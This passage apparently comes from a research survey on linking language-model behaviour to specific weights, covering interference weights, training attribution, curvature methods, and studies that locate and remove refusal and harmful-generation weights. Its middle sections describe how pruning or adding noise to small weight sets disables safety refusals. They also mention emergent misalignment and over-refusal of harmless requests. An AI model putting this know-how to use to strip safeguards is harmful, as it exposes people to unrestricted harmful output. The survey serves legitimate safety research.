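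*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) sets a stricter standard for linking components to one fact in one task. The components must be necessary, sufficient, and specific, meaning that changing them doesn't affect other facts or tasks. A high importance score, even one designed for safety such as Expected Safety Impact, is at best evidence of necessity.

### Effective but harmful

A weight can strongly affect a model's outputs and still make its predictions worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) measures these two effects separately.

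Researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and rewrote it as 331 million "virtual weights". Each virtual weight is the direct effect of one readable unit on another, such as the effect of the input token "IN" on the logit of "utions". The units include tokens, positions and features from a trained dictionary.

These effects all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so they overlap. For example, suppose three tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Writing (1, 0) to the residual stream raises the first token's logit by 1 but also raises the third's by 0.7, whether or not that is useful. This kind of overlap is thought to produce interference weights, which are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had studied them in an artificial setting.

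The new study gives each virtual weight two scores:

- **Effectiveness** estimates how far removing the weight would shift the output probabilities. For a weight w that acts directly on a token's logit, it is half of w² times the average of s²p(1 − p), where s is the activity of the source and p is the token's probability.
- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. It is negative for harmful weights.

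Effectiveness adapts the Fisher score to estimate the effect of removing a weight. With s = 1, a weight of 1 acting on a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. A weight of 3 acting on a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.00045, because the token is unlikely with or without the weight.

This is roughly what happened with "IN". The token's largest virtual weight promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it could only make predictions worse. But this weight was about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved plausible capitalised endings up the list, such as the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

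In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from a starting value of about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their size did far worse.

The signs are hard to measure because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues therefore averaged over a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness. Many uses of weight times gradient base the sign on a few prompts, so it may not hold for other text.

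The researchers had hoped that removing interference would leave a model small enough to read, but almost half of the sampled virtual weights were helpful on average. Keeping 99% of the total helpfulness would take about 13.6% of the virtual weights, or 45 million. They suspect better units would help more than a better score. The method also takes too much compute for large models. And because a virtual weight is a product of several matrices, nobody can delete just one from the original network.

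### Dividing a prediction among weights, examples and steps

All of these scores are computed from the finished model. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead traces how training produced a prediction. It starts with the untrained model's output and adds up every later change in that output, dividing each change among the weights that were updated and the training examples that caused the updates.

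Suppose the output is w², and one training step moves w from 1 to 1.5, raising the output from 1 to 2.25. Example A caused 0.3 of the movement in w and example B caused 0.2. The slope of w² is 2w, which averages 2.5 over the step, so A's share of the rise is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and B's is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Together they account for the full rise of 1.25. Using only the starting slope of 2 would have left 0.25 unexplained.

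This applies the idea behind integrated gradients to the path the weights took in training, instead of a straight line from a baseline. The formula also covers AdamW, where an example keeps influencing later steps through momentum. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, gets its own share. With 100 points per step, the method reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10 points, it matched only 75% of the answers of a transformer trained on modular arithmetic.

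To test the scores, Eichin and colleagues used them to rank the weights of a small image classifier, then set the lowest 70% to 99% to zero, leaving the output layer intact. The pruned classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method, which removes the smallest weights and retrains the network after each round. Its outputs also stayed closer to the original model's, but retraining would be expected to move the other classifier's outputs away. The comparison shows that the scores are informative, but it doesn't show that they work better than weight times gradient, which takes far less computation.

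ExPLAIND's score for a weight also differs from the effect of removing that weight. A weight that the training data never moved scores zero, even if the model depends on its starting value.

A complete set of scores has one number for every combination of training step, weight, training example and output, which is impossible to store for a large model. Eichin and colleagues instead simulated one training step at each of 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion weights. The scores reproduced the resulting changes in loss almost exactly. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the improvement early in training, and attention layers contributed more after about 60,000 steps.

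Eichin and colleagues warn against interpreting the scores as causal, since an exact accounting of one training run does not show what would have happened in another. In the arithmetic transformer, the scores suggested that the middle layers had learned a general method before the outer layers adapted to it. The researchers ran a separate causal test by copying the trained attention layer and first feed-forward matrix into an otherwise random model. This model generalised within 200 steps, while the original had taken more than 1,900 steps to reach perfect test accuracy.

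## Which weights carry safety behaviour

Studies of safety weights usually compare refusals with ordinary text, to rule out weights that the model needs for everything. Their estimates of the share of weights that matter still range from about 3% to less than 0.001%, partly because some researchers look for the weights behind refusals and others for those behind harmful answers.

### High on refusals, low on ordinary tasks

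Later work follows the method that Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They collected refusals from a Llama 2 chat model and a set of ordinary instructions and answers, then scored every weight on both sets with SNIP, the weight-times-gradient score. In each row of each weight matrix, they selected the weights that ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

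They then set the remaining candidates to zero and gave the model 100 harmful requests that they had not used for scoring. Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model raised the attack success rate from about zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. When the researchers instead removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without first striking out the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%.

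Random guessing would score about 37.5% on the six accuracy tests, because three offer two possible answers and three offer four. A fall from 58% to just over 50% therefore removes more than a third of the model's margin over guessing, and a model at 35% does no better than guessing. The safety measure is also imprecise, because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is gibberish.

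Information about harmfulness was much more widespread than the candidate weights. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head, and for more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But when they compared removals that reduced the model's accuracy equally, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusals less than removing the candidate weights did, so a component can contain information about harmfulness without refusals depending on it.

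Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, ran a similar search on Llama 2 7B chat. They scored each weight by its size times the size of its input, without gradients, and again excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers. They were worried that memory faults, accidental or deliberate, could damage a model stored on a phone. A damaged weight affects every later conversation and, if the model is running as an agent, may also affect many steps that no person sees.

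Most of the effect came from the second matrix of the feed-forward blocks. Removing the candidate weights in that matrix alone, 0.19% of the model, left 53% of harmful requests without a refusal. Accuracy on a short set of benchmarks fell only slightly, from 52.2% to 51.6%. Removing the candidates in every matrix, 2.95% of the model, raised the share of harmful requests without a refusal to 91% and lowered accuracy to 47.1%.

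This is still far from a hardware attack, because Karamat and Chamon changed the weights in software, and 0.19% of a model this size is about 13 million weights. They have not yet compared their candidates with random weights or with the largest weights. The comparison between matrices is also uneven. The attention output matrix looked much less important, but its candidates made up only 0.04% of the model's weights.

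### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replace both factors in SNIP's product. Their score for weight i is Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

ESI = |σᵢ × slope of S with respect to weight i|

S is the average safety of the model's replies to harmful prompts, and σᵢ is the typical spread of the weight.

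To compute S, the model writes replies to harmful prompts, and a judge model estimates the probability that each reply is safe. The judge is Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content. S is the average of these probabilities. It does not require a target text, so it avoids the problem of the shrinking "Sorry" gradient.

The obstacle is that the model samples its replies. At each step it picks one token at random according to its probabilities. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the pick unchanged, so backpropagation has no useful slope to follow from the judge back to the weights. Qi and colleagues get around this with a method called Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the chosen token with a blend of all the tokens:

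blend = softmax((logits + random noise) / temperature)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so the token with the highest total is a correct random sample from the model's probabilities. At a low temperature, that token makes up nearly all of the blend, but the blend still changes smoothly when the logits change.

Suppose the model gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the blend is 58% "Sorry", 37% "Sure" and 5% "The". At 0.1, it is 98.9% "Sorry" and 1.1% "Sure". The judge receives this blend in place of a real token, so backpropagation can run from the judge's verdict, through the blend, to the weights of the model that wrote the reply. The two models may have different vocabularies, so a lookup table matches identical tokens, and tokens without a match drop out.

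The second factor, the spread σ, represents how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight. SNIP uses the weight itself instead, because it estimates the effect of removing the weight. Qi and colleagues want to estimate the effect of fine-tuning, and they expect bigger changes where weights vary more. They estimate the spread from one saved copy of the model, in which each weight has only one value, so σ is presumably the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix.

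If all weights in a matrix share the same σ, the gradient alone determines their ranking within that matrix, and σ affects only how they rank against weights in other matrices. For example, a weight with a gradient of 0.2 in a matrix with a σ of 0.03 has an ESI of 0.006, while a weight with a gradient of 0.4 in a matrix with a σ of 0.01 has an ESI of 0.004.

### Disturbing the top 1%

To test the score, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-ranked weights and then gave the model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack, so gibberish didn't count as one. The table compares the score with SNIP and three other scores by attack success rate (%) after adding noise to 1% of the weights.

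| Model | No noise | Random weights | Best rival score | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.5 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before safety training | 55.1 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

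ESI outperformed the rival scores on every model, usually by a wide margin. On Llama 3 8B, noise on the top 0.1% of weights by ESI did more damage (42.4%) than noise on the top 1% by any rival score. Calculating ESI with a different judge model gave nearly the same result, 59.3% instead of 59.1%.

However, ESI scores weights only on safety, not on ordinary tasks, and the test did not measure how the noise affected the model's other abilities. The model still worked well enough to give fully compliant answers, but some of these weights may matter for much more than safety.

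Attack success rose on all eight models, which is also puzzling. Noise that averages zero is as likely to push a weight towards safety as away from it, so to a first-order approximation, attack success should have fallen about as often as it rose. The noise was probably large enough for curvature to matter. If so, the test shows that ESI finds fragile weights, but not that its slopes correctly predict the effect of changing them.

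### Value matrices and late experts

Qi and colleagues then added up the ESI scores in each layer to find where the safety-critical weights are. In dense models, which use all their weights on every token, most of these weights were in the middle layers. Many were in the value matrices, the part of attention that determines what information one token passes to another.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and the two Qwen3 models in the table, replace each feed-forward block with many, called experts, and send each token through only a few. In these models, the safety-critical weights were mostly in the experts of the late layers.

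Adding up scores favours components with more weights. Experts contain most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which may be why they dominate the map, but this would not explain why the late layers do. Size cannot explain the result for dense models, because the value matrices in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are among the smallest.

The studies of Llama 2 pointed to the feed-forward blocks instead. Wei and colleagues found less overlap there than in attention between the weights for refusals and those for ordinary tasks, and Karamat and Chamon found their strongest effect in these blocks. The difference may come from the models or from the methods. A search that excludes shared weights will favour parts of the model with little sharing, while ESI keeps shared weights.

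### Tuning or freezing only those weights

If a small set of weights controls safety, training only that set should make a model safer with little downside. Qi and colleagues call this Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET). They used 800 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, to train the 1% of weights with the highest ESI in three models that had not yet had safety training. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench (%).

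| Weights trained | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 55.1 | 41.2 |
| Random 1% | 61.2 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
| LoRA | 31.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
| SafeLoRA, a safety-focused variant | 25.4 | 17.9 | 13.6 |
| Top 1% by ESI (SET) | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| All weights | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

SET came within 1.2 percentage points of full training. The exact values are a little uncertain because the paper gives 5.2% for Llama 3 in one place and 9.1% in another. A model trained only on refusals could also reach a low rate by refusing too much, and Qi and colleagues did not test harmless requests that only sound dangerous. SET hardly affected scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, but the team measured these on versions of the models that had already learned to follow instructions.

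Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) helps a safe model stay safe while it learns a new task, by training only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI. After Llama 3 8B learned to classify news stories this way, HarmBench attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time, up from 15.0% before. Training a random 10% of the weights instead raised the rate to 25.4%, and the model classified news no better than with SPA.

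According to the paper's abstract, SPA keeps the loss of safety within 1%. That is roughly true on HarmBench, where the loss was 0.1 to 1.1 points across three models and three tasks. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, it was 1.7 to 2.0 points. Training random weights reduced safety by about 15 to 18 points there, so SPA still prevented most of the loss.

Wei and colleagues had earlier tried and failed to preserve refusals by freezing weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusals even though the examples are harmless. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after fine-tuning.

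| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, but the model still stopped refusing after training on 50 or more examples. They suggest that the training built new pathways around the frozen weights.

Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these results. SPA left only 10% of the weights free to change, the ones with the least influence on safety, while Wei and colleagues always left at least a third free. Their fine-tuning also damaged safety far more. It raised the attack success rate on an unprotected model from almost zero to 94%, whereas the training in the SPA experiments worsened an unprotected model's HarmBench result by about 10 points. How well SPA would protect a model against the more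 damaging kind of fine-tuning is an open question.

### Weights for writing a harmful answer

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model uses to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing.

They used SNIP's product with the loss on harmful answers, but kept its sign to select weights whose removal should make such answers less likely. They then excluded weights that were important for ordinary instructions. This left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

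Removing these weights made the models answer fewer harmful requests, but more frequent refusals alone could explain that. So Orgad and colleagues also tested the models with refusals disabled and the opening words of a compliant reply already supplied. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail.

They cut this score by 82% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 91% and 95% in two Qwen2.5 models on requests from the dataset they had used to find the weights. The models' accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most 5 points, but their replies often collapsed into repetition. The effect was weaker on requests from another dataset, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, meaning it kept about half of its ability to write harmful answers.

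Three controls suggest that the weights are special:

- Removing random weights, matched for number, size and matrix, did almost nothing.
- Removing the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmful answers less.
- The same search on trivia answers found no separable set. Removing the weights for trivia reduced harmful answers roughly in proportion.

The weights also appear to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. In one test, the researchers identified these weights using only requests for malware, leaving out any request that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Removing them still greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

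Safety training seems to make harmful generation easier to separate from the rest of the model, an effect Orgad and colleagues call mechanistic compression. With the drop in trivia scores limited to 5 points, removing the weights linked to harmful generation cut harmful answers by 92% in the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 48% in the version before that training.

The researchers tested the removal at the published training stages of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. With refusals disabled, and a loss of up to 10 points on trivia, removing the weights cut harmful answers by 39% after training on example conversations and by 94% after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better replies over worse ones. The stages differ in more than their safety content, so the researchers say only a controlled experiment could establish the cause.

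### Recognising harm

Orgad and colleagues next checked whether models without these weights still understood what was harmful. They asked the models whether a request was harmful and, separately, why. The table compares each model before and after removal.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
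| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Recognition survived much better than generation, which supports the claim that they depend on different weights. But the paper's phrase "largely preserved" is generous, since Llama now classified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful.

The researchers also had to supply the start of each reply to get these results. Without it, Qwen refused to explain 99% of harmful requests, up from 1%. The models also became more cautious about harmless subjects. Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2%, while Qwen mostly apologised and then answered.

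The underlying knowledge also remained. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the models could write harmful answers again, although some of these answers had the form of instructions but no usable content.

The weights for refusal and for harmful generation were also spread differently through the network. In each of three models, removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as removing them from every layer. For harmful generation, removing weights from a similarly short stretch of layers did not match the full effect in any model. Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate with intact abilities behind it.

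### The link to emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Two earlier abstracts of the same study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributed this to the compact set of weights. If all kinds of harm share the same few weights, training that changes those weights for one kind would affect the others.

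The revised paper drops that explanation. Removing the weights for harmful answers before fine-tuning only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Removing a second set of weights reduced it much more reliably. To find these weights, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad advice and used its answers to score the weights of the original model. They then removed the top-scoring weights from the original and fine-tuned it on the same kind of advice.

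The resulting model gave bad advice as readily as before but was less often harmful on other subjects. Removing weights found using one kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, usually also helped when the fine-tuning data was about another, such as extreme sports. Removing random weights did not help. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to depend on weights that are shared across kinds of bad advice and mostly separate from those a model uses to comply with harmful requests. In one case, removing the emergent misalignment weights clearly damaged Qwen2.5 14B's coding.

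### Directions that amplify everything

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning protect directions, which are patterns of change across many weights, instead of single weights. They subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and assume that the main directions of the difference are specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights.

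The method splits any later update to the model into a part along the safety directions and a part at right angles to them. For example, if an update is (3, 4) and the only safety direction is (1, 0), the part along it is (3, 0), which has 9/25, or 36%, of the update's squared length.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update along the safety directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematical one. The directions contained about the same share of both, and no more than random directions did.

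But that share improved mathematics more than an equal share along random directions did, and it also made the harmful model more harmful. Almost any change along these directions appears to have a strong effect on the model's behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and tried to filter out the harm by deleting the part of the update along the safety directions. The model became less harmful, but no faster than when they deleted random directions, and it lost more of its mathematical ability. They also directly compared the updates from useful, harmful and safety training, and the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

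The paper concludes that no linear subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations, isolates safety. Its experiments support a narrower claim, because all of the safety directions came from whole training updates, so each one mixes a great many weights. A list of 80,000 individual weights also defines a linear subspace, but the experiments did not test a subspace of this kind.

### A choice between two replies

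*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) argues that safety behaviour should depend on only a small part of the model, because a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning. Safety training only has to teach it how to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, along with a few stock refusals.

One study scored whole neurons and input channels instead of single weights, and sorted them by whether they serve only safety, only ordinary tasks, both or neither. In Llama 3 8B, 1.4% of these units served only safety. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 29% to 93% when the model had no system prompt (standing instructions from its developer). Average accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 61.2% to 57.6%.

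Li and Kim also report that freezing 7.5% of the units preserved safety during fine-tuning. Since only about 1.4% served safety alone, most of the frozen units presumably served ordinary tasks too. Preserving safety during further training may therefore require protecting many units that ordinary tasks also use. This is closer to what Ponkshe and colleagues found than the hypothesis suggests.

For direct evidence, Li and Kim compared a model's activations on a harmful request alone with its activations when "Sorry, I can't" or "Here's how" followed the request. In safety-trained models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those with the refusal. In models without safety training, they were closer to those with the compliant opening. Li and Kim accept that this result is necessary for the hypothesis but does not prove it.

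*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) gives a compatible account from experiments on artificial data. In these experiments, safety training made small changes to the feed-forward weights, which steered unsafe inputs into directions those weights ignore. Jailbreak prompts worked because their activations resembled those of safe prompts.

The findings on harmful generation fit the hypothesis less well. Even with refusals disabled, Orgad and colleagues could remove harmful generation far more cleanly after preference training than before it. If safety training taught a model only when to refuse, disabling refusals should make it behave much as it did before the training. Preference training seems to have also changed how the model writes harmful answers.

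### How far the studies disagree

The studies examined different behaviours and different parts of the model:

| Study | Behaviour | Parts selected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Refusing | Single weights | Under 3% |
| Li and Kim | Refusing | Neurons and input channels | 1.3–1.4% |
| Karamat and Chamon | Refusing | Single weights in one type of matrix | 0.19% |
| Qi and colleagues | Giving safe replies | Single weights | 1% in the main tests |
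| Orgad and colleagues | Writing harmful answers | Single weights | 0.0005–0.001% |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Learning from useful or harmful data | Directions of training updates | No safety-specific directions found |

Each share depends on a cutoff that the researchers chose, often by weighing the loss of safety or harmfulness against the loss of accuracy, so the shares are not rival estimates of one quantity. Qi and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.1% to 5%, and the damage kept growing.

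Removing weights shows which ones a finished model relies on, while splitting updates by direction shows whether a filter could keep the useful part of future training and discard the harmful part. The freezing experiments on Llama 2 suggest that a model could rely on a small set of weights to refuse and still lose its refusals through changes to almost any of the others.

Researchers still disagree about how cleanly safety behaviour separates from general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues describe safety as highly entangled with general learning, while Orgad and colleagues describe harmful generation as largely separable from it. The false alarms and the refused financial questions indicate that the separation is partial, at least for models of this size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues found no separation at 1.5 billion weights, separation with a notable loss of general ability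 at 7 billion, and the cleanest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

A removal test may not identify a unique set of weights, even for a single behaviour. Orgad and colleagues compared two sets whose removal stopped Llama 3.1 8B from refusing, one found by the 2024 method and the other by their own. The set from the 2024 method was about 2,600 times as large. Removing either set had similar effects on behaviour, but the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%.

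## Curvature of the loss and the decomposition of weights

Most of the scores described so far multiply a slope by the size of a change. Training pushes the average slopes close to zero, so these scores can miss weights that are essential to the trained model's performance. For example, suppose that moving two weights by distances a and b from their trained values raises the average loss by 50a² + 0.005b². Both slopes are zero at the trained values, but moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by only 0.00005. Curvature distinguishes the two weights, since it is 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

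The diagonal Fisher information measures curvature one weight at a time and therefore misses patterns that involve many weights. The full Hessian includes these patterns but is far too large to store, so researchers look for approximations that still describe directions across many weights.

### K-FAC

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) in 2015 to speed up training. It handles one weight matrix at a time and ignores interactions between matrices. On a single token, a matrix's gradient (the outer product of its input x and error signal δ) is rarely zero, even when the average gradient is. The matrix's curvature table is approximately the average, over many tokens, of each slope times every other slope. K-FAC splits that average into two smaller ones:

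curvature ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of δδᵀ and A = average of xxᵀ

A records which entries of the input tend to be large together, and G does the same for the error signal. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A. For a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the full table would have about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and G together have 137 million. The error signals come from targets sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labelled data.

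K-FAC's split is exact only if the inputs and the errors vary independently. Suppose a weight receives an input of 2 with an error of 0.5 on one token, and an input of 0 with an error of 1 on another. Its average squared slope is 0.5. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared error, 0.625, and gets 1.25. It overestimates the curvature because the larger error fell on a token where the weight had no effect.

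A and G each have a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strong the inputs or errors are along it. Pairing an input direction with an error direction gives a direction for changing the whole matrix, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. If the input eigenvalues are 9 and 1 and the error eigenvalues are 4 and 0.1, the four pairs have curvatures of 36, 4, 0.9 and 0.1. Some methods for estimating the influence of training examples use a version of K-FAC that corrects these products.

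### Why memorised text ends up in flat directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used K-FAC to look for the weights a model uses to recite training text word for word. They chose OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, and collected A and G for its feed-forward matrices from about 20 million tokens.

Earlier work had linked memorisation to high curvature. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, a slight change to the weights involved can sharply increase the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues expected memorisation to show low curvature when averaged over many passages, because each memorised passage is sensitive to different directions in weight space. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one passage and 0 on a million others, for an average of about 0.0001. A direction with a curvature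 of 1 on every passage has an average of 1, so it ranks far higher.

The activations matched this prediction. At the feed-forward input of layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text than to memorised text.

Curvature is less reliable for judging single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the input in image generators. A gap between the curvature on training and validation images showed when a model had begun to memorise, but the curvature at one image did not reflect how often the model copied it.

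### Removing the flat directions

To edit a matrix, Merullo and colleagues rewrote it as a weighted sum of the K-FAC directions. They kept the directions with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. In the four-pair example, they would keep only the first pair, because 36 is already 88% of the total of 41. They edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model.

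The main test gave the model 64 tokens from a training passage it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. Another test used the last eight tokens of famous historical quotes, which were not used to choose the settings. The table compares K-FAC with two other edits. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to remove. The other edit uses only the weights. It splits a matrix into perpendicular pieces by singular value decomposition (SVD) and removes the smallest ones.

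| Edit | Training passages recited (%) | Quotes recited (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet transferred poorly to the quotes, and it often replaced a memorised passage with the word "measure" repeated over and over. But SVD, which needs no gradients, did about as well as K-FAC on this model, though K-FAC was clearly better on the quotes in a version with one billion weights (27.7% recited, against 39.6% with SVD).

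All three edits made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the memorised text may still have been in the model. When the researchers varied where the prompts began, the average length of text that the K-FAC-edited model recited verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring some back. They also used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the method still needed some labels.

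An experiment on image classifiers gave a cleaner test. The researchers had assigned random labels to 10% of the training images, so they knew exactly what the model had memorised. After the K-FAC edit, the classifier gave the false label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Arithmetic falls, logic mostly holds

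The same edit had very different effects on the language model's other abilities. After the edit, its scores were 95–106% of the original on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on questions where it had to recall the facts itself, and 66–74% on mathematics. The table gives some of the accuracies (%).

| Task | No edit | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
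| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with an article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than K-FAC did but left arithmetic and trivia performance nearly intact, so general damage to the model does not explain why K-FAC made both worse.

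In one GSM8K problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The example of an improvement in logic is less convincing. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the original model answered True and the edited one answered False, which is correct. But the edited model made two mistakes that cancelled out. It evaluated "False or not (True)" as True, and it applied the operators in the wrong order.

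Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of fact. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. This fits the averaging argument, since a direction that the model uses on few texts will have low average curvature whatever it does. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the flat directions contain memorised sums or a precise method of calculation that ordinary text rarely requires. In either case, a direction with low average curvature can be essential to a task that is rare in the sample.

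### Splitting a network into parts

K-FAC ranks directions by how much the average loss depends on them, but it doesn't ensure that each direction has one recognisable function. It also requires the input directions to be perpendicular, while the features in a network often overlap.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed learning the parts instead. They argue that if a model stores the fact that the sky is blue, some pattern of weights implements it, perhaps scattered over several layers. Removing that pattern should change the model's answers about the sky and nothing else. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), searches for parts that add up to the original weights. It tries to make each part as simple as possible and to use as few parts as possible for any one input.

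APD used gradients to decide which parts the network needs for a given input. For each part, it multiplied each weight's gradient by the part's share of that weight and added up the products. This is the weight-times-gradient score applied to a whole part. APD then kept the k parts with the highest scores, ran the network with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on tiny networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One network compressed five inputs into a vector of two numbers. APD found five parts that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998), though they were about 11% too small. In another network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and APD found a separate part for each function.

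The method looked difficult to scale up. Each part took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. The scores were also first-order approximations, which can fail when attention is saturated.

### From slopes to masks

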